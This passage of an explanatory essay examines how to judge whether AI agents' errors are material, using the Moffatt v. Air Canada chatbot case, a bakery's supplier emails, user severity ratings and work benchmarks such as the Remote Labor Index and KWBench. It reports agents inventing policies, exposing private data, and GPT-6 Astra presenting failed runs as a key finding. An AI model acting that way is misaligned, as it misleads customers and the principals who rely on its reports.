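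### The sender and the recipient

An email has two users, the principal who sends it and the recipient who acts on it. An error can be material to only one of them.

Suppose the bakery owner's agent tells a customer that she can collect her cake until 6 p.m., but the shop closes at 5. The customer drives 20 miles and finds the door locked. She has already paid, so the owner loses nothing that day. In another email, the agent quotes an office manager £30 instead of £40 for the cakes she orders every Friday. Her firm pays and she would order them at either price, so the mistake makes no difference to her, but it costs the owner £520 a year.

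Someone judging an email therefore has to apply the test twice, once for each reader. The recipient is often a known user in the Restatement's sense, because the agent is answering her question.

An email can also create a commitment for the person the agent works for. A business owner can ignore a wrong price in the agent's report once she knows it is wrong, but if the agent sends that price to a customer, the customer may expect her to honour it.

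### A flight to Toronto

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that a principal can have to pay for what an automated system told a customer. The case concerned a chat message, not an email. Business Law Today points out that this is not a court decision.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and later a flight home for C$845.38. Moffatt applied for the refund the day before flying home.

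Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow requests after the trip. In February 2023 one of its employees admitted that the chatbot's reply had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the reply had also linked to a page with the correct rule.

The tribunal did not think the page cured the error. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The page was part of the "total mix" of information, to borrow the term from *TSC*, but it contradicted the chatbot, and Moffatt had no way of knowing which was right. A reader who followed every link would have noticed the contradiction, but the tribunal evidently had in mind a less suspicious reader who asks a company a question and relies on the answer.

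Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, and found this consistent with Moffatt asking about the discount before booking and applying for it promptly afterwards. It also rejected what it took to be Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

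Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tribunal thought the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and fees, the total came to C$812.02.

The decision contains two errors of C$10. The tickets cost C$1,640.36 in total, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36 and so replaced Moffatt's correct subtraction with a wrong one. It also overstated the cheaper fare to Toronto by C$10 when it added the fare, charges and tax. Both errors reduced the amount awarded to Moffatt, who should have received C$670.88. The C$20 shortfall is 3 per cent of that, and probably immaterial to a decision about whether to challenge the award, because a challenge would take time worth more than C$20.

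C$650.88 is trivial to the airline, but Moffatt's decision whether to take the trip depended on the chatbot's answer. A company that judged errors only by their effect on its own accounts would call this one immaterial, unless it had given the same answer to thousands of customers.

A customer who doubts an answer can question it at once in a chat, but has to write back and wait if it came by email. The tribunal's reasons were also about a company's website. But their main point, that a customer may rely on an answer from the company, seems to apply at least as well to an email from its support department.

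Cursor's chatbot invented a restriction, whereas Air Canada's offered a benefit that did not exist. The promised refund gave Moffatt a reason to come back and claim it with a screenshot of the chat, and the airline then noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. A customer who is wrongly told that something isn't allowed has nothing to claim and may leave. A company that waits for complaints will therefore probably miss more invented restrictions than invented benefits.

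### Five mistakes in one order

The bakery owner wants to try a new supplier, Dale Mill. She asks her agent to email an order for 20 sacks of rye flour for Thursday 12 November, offering £18 a sack. She also wants the email to say that if the rye is good, she will move her regular order of white flour from Moor Mill to Dale Mill in January. The table shows five mistakes the agent might make, each considered separately.

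| Mistake | User affected | Decision | Likely loss | Does a follow-up repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flour" spelled "fluor" | Dale Mill, barely | None | None | Not worth sending |
| A curt tone: "Deliver Thursday. No excuses." | Dale Mill, and later the owner | Whether the mill does her a favour next time | Perhaps one refused rush order | Mostly, if she is friendly |
| Delivery on 19 November | The owner | When the mill sends its van | £160 | Yes, if it arrives before the mill plans its deliveries |
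| A price of £20 a sack | The owner | Whether the mill accepts her offer | £40 | Yes, before the mill accepts; afterwards perhaps only as a favour |
| The email goes to Moor Mill | The owner and both mills | Whether Moor Mill keeps giving her a discount | £280, plus £160 if the rye never comes | Only the missing order |

If the date is wrong, the owner has to buy 20 sacks locally at £26 each, £8 more per sack than she offered Dale Mill. If the price is wrong, she pays £2 too much per sack. In both cases the mill acts on the error but the owner bears the loss, so a test based only on the recipient's interests would miss both errors.

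The last mistake costs the most, although every word of the email is correct. Moor Mill sells her 20 sacks of white flour a week, with a loyalty discount of £2 a sack. Once it knows that she plans to leave, it may stop the discount for the seven weeks left in the year, which would cost her 20 × £2 × 7 = £280. Dale Mill has also received no order. Unless she notices in time, she has to buy the rye locally as well, and her loss rises to £440.

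The addressee can matter more than anything in the text because what is material depends on who reads it. Dale Mill would read the sentence about January as a promise of more business, while Moor Mill would read it as a warning that a customer is leaving. A reviewer who checked the text line by line against the owner's instructions would find nothing wrong with it.

A wrong address isn't always serious. If the email had gone to a florist, he would probably have deleted it, and only the missing rye would have mattered. The danger is greatest when the email contains something private that the wrong reader can use against the sender. If the owner has ten seconds to check a draft, she should look at the address first, then the price and the date.

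### When a correction comes too late

If an agent finds a mistake in a report that the owner hasn't used yet, it can replace the report. If the mistake is in an email it has sent, the agent can send a correction, but it may not be able to recall the original, and the recipient may already have acted on it.

The loss from some mistakes depends on how soon somebody notices them. Suppose the owner has a 70 per cent chance of spotting the wrong delivery date before Dale Mill plans its deliveries. The expected loss is then 0.3 × £160 = £48. An agent that rereads its sent emails and reports mistakes promptly could reduce this loss further.

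Noticing the mistake quickly doesn't help once Moor Mill has read about her plans. If there is an even chance that the mill will stop the discount, the expected loss is £140, whether she notices after a minute or a month. Asking the mill to ignore the email would only confirm that it contained something important.

Truell's correction on Reddit was worth making because it could change what Cursor's customers believed, but it could reach only those who saw the post. Anyone who had already cancelled because of the false policy would also have had to decide to resubscribe.

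The simplest precaution is for the agent to show the principal a draft, so that she can check the email like any other deliverable before anyone relies on it. This suits the order to Dale Mill, but a company that answers thousands of customers a day uses an agent so that nobody has to read each reply. It could let the agent send replies that repeat a published policy, and have a person read any reply that announces a rule the agent can't find in writing. Such a check might have caught Sam's email.

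### How serious users think these failures are

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how agents let down the people who delegate to them. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to find 4,367 that contained complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. They sorted these complaints into 23 kinds of failure, then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate how serious the failures were, from 1 to 5. Each participant rated five kinds, so each kind received only 14 to 17 ratings.

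None of the 23 categories is specifically about emails, but several cover things that can go wrong when an agent sends one. Sending the owner's plans to Moor Mill would count as exposing information to people who shouldn't have it. That category had the second-highest average score, 4.14, after bypassing security controls at 4.24. One Reddit user described an agent that revealed the names and reservation times of real customers.

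Participants were much less bothered by an agent that asks for permission unnecessarily, which they rated at 1.93. This supports showing the principal a draft of any email that contains something private. A user who has to approve forty emails a day might feel differently, but the scenarios did not test that.

Only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of information had experienced it. Participants who had experienced a failure generally rated it about 0.6 points less serious than those who only thought it plausible. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain part of the high score, though probably not the whole 2.2-point gap between exposing information and asking too often.

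Participants also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. This is a particular problem with email, because the evidence may be in someone else's inbox. The owner might learn of her agent's mistake only when Moor Mill's next invoice arrives without the discount.

All 73 participants rated failures from the perspective of people who delegate work, so their ratings don't measure how serious a recipient would find an invented policy. Cursor's customers might have scored Sam's email differently than Anysphere's managers would have.

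In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents, drawn from two public databases, in which an AI system had harmed or failed someone who used or encountered it. They separated cases in which a person took part in each step from those in which the system acted largely alone. The second group included harm to people who had never used the system, and actions that nobody could undo. They did not ask anyone to rate the incidents. Public databases contain mainly cases that attracted attention, so the study can't show how often an agent's emails cause such harm. For example, a wrong delivery date that costs a bakery £160 would be unlikely to appear in either database.

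## The Remote Labor Index: whether a reasonable client would accept the work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that measures whether an agent's work is good enough to pay for, which ratings of imagined failures can't show. They gave agents real freelance jobs and had people judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept the results.

The reasonable client is an imagined person, like the auditors' reasonable user, but makes a different decision. The client decides whether to accept the whole job or send it back. The user already has the work and will use it to decide something else, such as whether to sign a lease.

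### 240 jobs that people had already done

Each of the 240 projects consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and the work a human professional delivered. In one project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, which is pointed at both ends. The job is to produce a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

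Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They left out jobs that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the outcome. They also left out content writing, because AI could already do many such jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the remaining projects are mostly multimedia work, so the scores show little about how well agents write reports or emails.

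Three evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's, and the majority decides. Each chooses one of three ratings:

1. The agent's version doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is much worse, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's.

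The *automation rate* is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. A version that meets the brief slightly less well than the professional's but is still acceptable doesn't exactly fit any of the three ratings.

The evaluators also allow a "zone of acceptable error". If the professional's version has minor flaws or lacks something unimportant, they don't penalise the agent for similar faults. The original client's acceptance of that version therefore counts as evidence of what doesn't matter, much as the government's payments did in *Escobar*, though the client may never have noticed the flaws.

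### Why a checklist was not enough

At first, Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for each project, but they found that an agent's work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Suppose the bakery owner orders a logo that must be blue, include a loaf and stay readable at the size of a stamp. An agent's logo could meet all three requirements and still look too amateurish for her to use.

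The Remote Labor Index asked evaluators for one judgment of each project as a whole, with a written explanation. Evaluators looked through the files for major problems and stopped early if they found a critical flaw that made the work unusable. They had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average.

A checklist can also give a serious error too little weight, as happened with the wrong main finding in the earthquake project. A single overall verdict avoids this. But it gives the same rating to very different failures, which Mazeika and colleagues sorted into four kinds:

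| Problem | Share of agents' deliverables | How the client might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | By looking at it |
| Something missing | 35.7% | By comparing it with the brief |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | By trying to open them |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% | Perhaps only when a builder uses two drawings that disagree |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some deliverables had several problems. The last column is a guess at how a client would discover each problem. A corrupted file is useless, but it can't mislead anyone. Two drawings that show different versions of a house look fine separately, so a client could act on either.

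### Agreement when nearly everything fails

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on whether a deliverable passed. This sounds impressive, but at launch even the best agent passed only 2.5 per cent of the time. Two people who each accepted 2.5 per cent of the work at random, without looking at it, would agree even more often:

0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 95.1 per cent

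Nearly all of this agreement would be about failures. Suppose two evaluators who examine the work judge 1,000 deliverables and disagree about 56, which gives 94.4 per cent agreement. If they both accept 20, they both reject the remaining 924. Of the 76 deliverables that at least one evaluator accepted, both accepted only 20, or about a quarter.

The evaluators also judged which of two agents' deliverables was better, or whether they were equal. They agreed in 56.9 per cent of these comparisons, which is above the 33 per cent expected by chance but far below 94 per cent.

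The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, to catch work that should have failed. Two of them also checked one deliverable from each of 50 random projects for wrongful rejections and found none. But the sample was small. If evaluators wrongly rejected 5.8 per cent of the work, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding no wrongful rejections in a sample of 50 (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). That error rate would be more than twice the best agent's score at launch.

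High agreement between evaluators is more informative as agents improve. If evaluators accept 15.8 per cent of the work, they would agree by chance only about 73 per cent of the time, so 94 per cent agreement would be a good result. However, Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall because more complex work is harder to judge.

### From 2.5 to 15.8 per cent

The new results came out in July 2026, less than a year after the benchmark launched in October 2025. The counts in the table come from multiplying each percentage by 240, the total number of projects.

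| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the leader before July | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5 scores 15.8 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Both organisations that developed the benchmark now give this figure, the Center for AI Safety in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Scale Labs on the leaderboard in *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent. Fable 5 leads the leaderboard, which does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

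The models also had more help in July. At launch, agents that controlled a computer had an hour per project by default, and no agent spent more than $30. In July they had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic raised no more objections or the budget ran out. The Center found this useful because agents were too optimistic about their own work.

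Better conditions probably don't explain most of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that agents already had much more time and better software when Claude Opus 4.5 took the test, but it scored only about 4 per cent.

The agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the time a human had needed for the job increased. Agents still could not do some tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long coding and art projects in minutes. A client therefore can't assume that a job needs less checking because a human could do it quickly.

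### An automated client

Having several people judge every project is expensive, so the Center tried replacing them with a model. This automated judge opened both versions in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

The Center calibrated the judge on work by four earlier agents. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3 per cent of this work overall, or about 32 of 960 deliverables. The Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share, then tested it on work by two newer models.

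| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators accepted | 6.25% (15 projects) | 8.33% (20 projects) |
| The judge accepted | 17.9% (43 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |
| Accepted only by the judge, at a minimum | 28 projects | 25 projects |

The last row gives the result if the judge accepted everything the humans accepted. Even then, humans had rejected well over half of the work the judge accepted.

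The calibration matched only the overall share of projects the judge accepted, so the judge could still accept the wrong ones. Suppose the judge scores projects on how good they look, and only 3 in 100 projects from older models reach the pass mark of 90. A newer model's work looks better, so 18 in 100 of its projects reach 90, though only 6 are sound. In this example, the pass mark worked for the older models only because their bad work usually looked bad.

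The judge was much better at ranking the models. Its order had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 would mean an identical order, and it put both new models well above the older ones. The ranking is useful for choosing a model, but it gives little help to a client who wants to know whether she can accept a particular floor plan without looking at it.

### The bathroom that wasn't in the model

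The Center for AI Safety gives an example of a fault that such a judge could miss. The brief supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements of a home. It required a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom looked good, but it came from an image generator. The 3D model delivered with it was misshapen and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge would have to open the 3D file, look at the room from different sides and compare it with the picture. The Center thinks automated judges fail here because they, like the agents they judge, are bad at operating the software.

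Clients normally expect such a picture to be a view of the 3D model, so it implies that a room with these measurements can look like this. In *Omnicare*'s terms, the picture has a false basis even if the client likes the design.

How much this matters depends on what the bakery owner does with the picture. Suppose she gets a similar picture of her second shop, showing a cake counter two metres long, but the wall behind it is only 1.8 metres. The fake does her no harm if she only uses it to choose the colour of the tiles, but if she orders the counter, she pays for one that doesn't fit.

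She may also not have software that opens 3D files. The agent could have told her in one sentence that it had not made the picture from the model, and she would then have known to measure the wall before ordering.

### What acceptance leaves out

An acceptable deliverable can still contain a material error. According to Mazeika and colleagues, evaluation was quick because agents' work often had glaring errors. As agents improve, more of the remaining errors may be hard to spot, like the wrong growth rate in the bakery report. An evaluator with 20 minutes could easily accept that report, and so could a reasonable client.

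But rejected work may contain no material error in the legal sense. Some agents delivered childlike drawings made of basic shapes. These drawings contain no misstatement, and the client can see at once that they are no good.

The ring is a harder case. The Center thought Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but still found it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. A customer choosing between rose and yellow gold could probably still decide from the pictures, but a jeweller who wanted to make the ring from the 3D model would have to redesign the prongs. The ring fails the benchmark in either case because the benchmark measures whether the job is finished, not what someone could safely do with the result.

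Evaluators set aside their own taste and judge as a reasonable client would, which makes the results more consistent but leaves out the known user. They can't know what this client cared about beyond the brief, and the agents can't find out because they were instructed not to ask questions. That restriction suits a benchmark in which every agent must do the same job, but it rules out the kind of dialogue that *Montgomery* requires of doctors. Brand and Burnham also wonder what helps evaluators think like a customer with money at stake rather than judge by superficial qualities.

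The automation rate also does not reflect each project's value. Manus passed 2.5 per cent of the projects at launch, but those were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 per cent. Counting dollars gives more weight to expensive jobs, but a job's price is a poor guide to the harm an error could do. For example, the bakery owner might pay $50 for a sales report and then sign a ten-year lease because of it.

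### Who decides which errors are serious

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, by contrast, experts compare an AI's work with a human professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie. OpenAI had professionals devise the 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations and include preparing a quote for medical equipment. When Brand and Burnham wrote in February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60 per cent of the comparisons and tied 14 per cent.

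A preference shows little about how serious the faults are. The AI's quote might lose because its layout is ugly, even though the customer could still use it. It might also win because it is better written, despite leaving out a safety standard, and she may then order equipment she isn't allowed to install. The experts decide for themselves how to weigh layout, writing and omissions.

OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval. According to the Center for AI Safety, the grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI did not consider it a full substitute for human experts.

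*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) defines in advance which errors are serious. The benchmark has 223 workplace tasks, each with some mandatory criteria. A response that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise, the remaining criteria affect its score.

The mandatory criteria are based on mistakes that an experienced professional would expect a junior colleague to make. In one task, a buyer offers to acquire a company, gives it 48 hours to reply, and asks it not to negotiate with anyone else for 60 days. A model may calculate the company's value carefully but miss that the buyer probably set the deadline because it thinks the company is underpriced and wants to stop the company from finding out. A memo with this mistake scores zero even if it meets half of the other criteria, which is about the average for responses that fail a mandatory one. The managers could trust the memo because its calculation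 is competent, and accept a low offer.

The best of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria in 27.9 per cent of tasks, though newer models may do better. When models met these criteria, they went on to score about 83 per cent on average, so most of the difference between models came from whether they recognised the problem. They could often explain the relevant idea when asked directly, but didn't apply it unprompted.

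KWBench comes closer than the Remote Labor Index to the legal test because a mandatory criterion can check for a single omission that would mislead the reader. People with experience of similar situations reviewed the tasks and the reasoning behind the answers. But somebody has to predict the important mistakes, so a memo that avoids all the predicted ones but invents a second bidder might pass.

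Some legal benchmarks use a similar rule. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), work with a "material factual error", such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, which tests whether models can complete legal assignments. The rule is sensible for documents that lawyers may file in court, but it is stricter than the test in *TSC*, under which some of Deloitte's false references would hardly matter.

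The language model judge in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores each error from 0 to 10 after the agent has finished, so it can give different scores to a misspelled name and a deleted database even if nobody predicted either error.

The bakery report shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose the report passes every item on a 20-item checklist except the annual growth rate, which it gives as 9 per cent instead of 3.

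| Method | Who decides what is serious | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain checklist | Whoever writes the items | It scores 19 out of 20, or 95% |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators imagining a reasonable client | It fails if they notice the error and think she would reject the report |
| GDPval | Experts choosing between two versions | It may win if it is better written than the human's |
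| KWBench | The people who set the mandatory criteria | It scores zero if the growth rate is mandatory, and otherwise loses only some marks |
| Severity score from 0 to 10 | A language model reading the record | It may get a low severity score if the owner never mentioned the lease |

A mandatory criterion for the growth rate gives the best answer, but only someone who knew about the lease would have thought to make it mandatory.

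### When the principal is the judge

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, such as designing charts and planning research projects, so the people who set the standard are the ones who would have to use the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But if a person had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

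One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why a score of 65 per cent can be misleading. It ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who planned further research around that finding would have been studying the effect of a faulty setting, however well GPT-6 Astra had done the rest of the work.

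"Rejected or revised" includes both minor and serious faults, as it did for METR's maintainers. A designer may need ten minutes to fix a chart with too much text, while the experiment has to be run again. These are also the standards of one organisation, and a less demanding client might be happy with the crowded chart.

In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

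But Epoch now partly automates one step in its daily work, making basic charts. Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch had inspected the charts before it decided to partly automate the step, so its acceptance is good evidence in *Escobar*'s terms.
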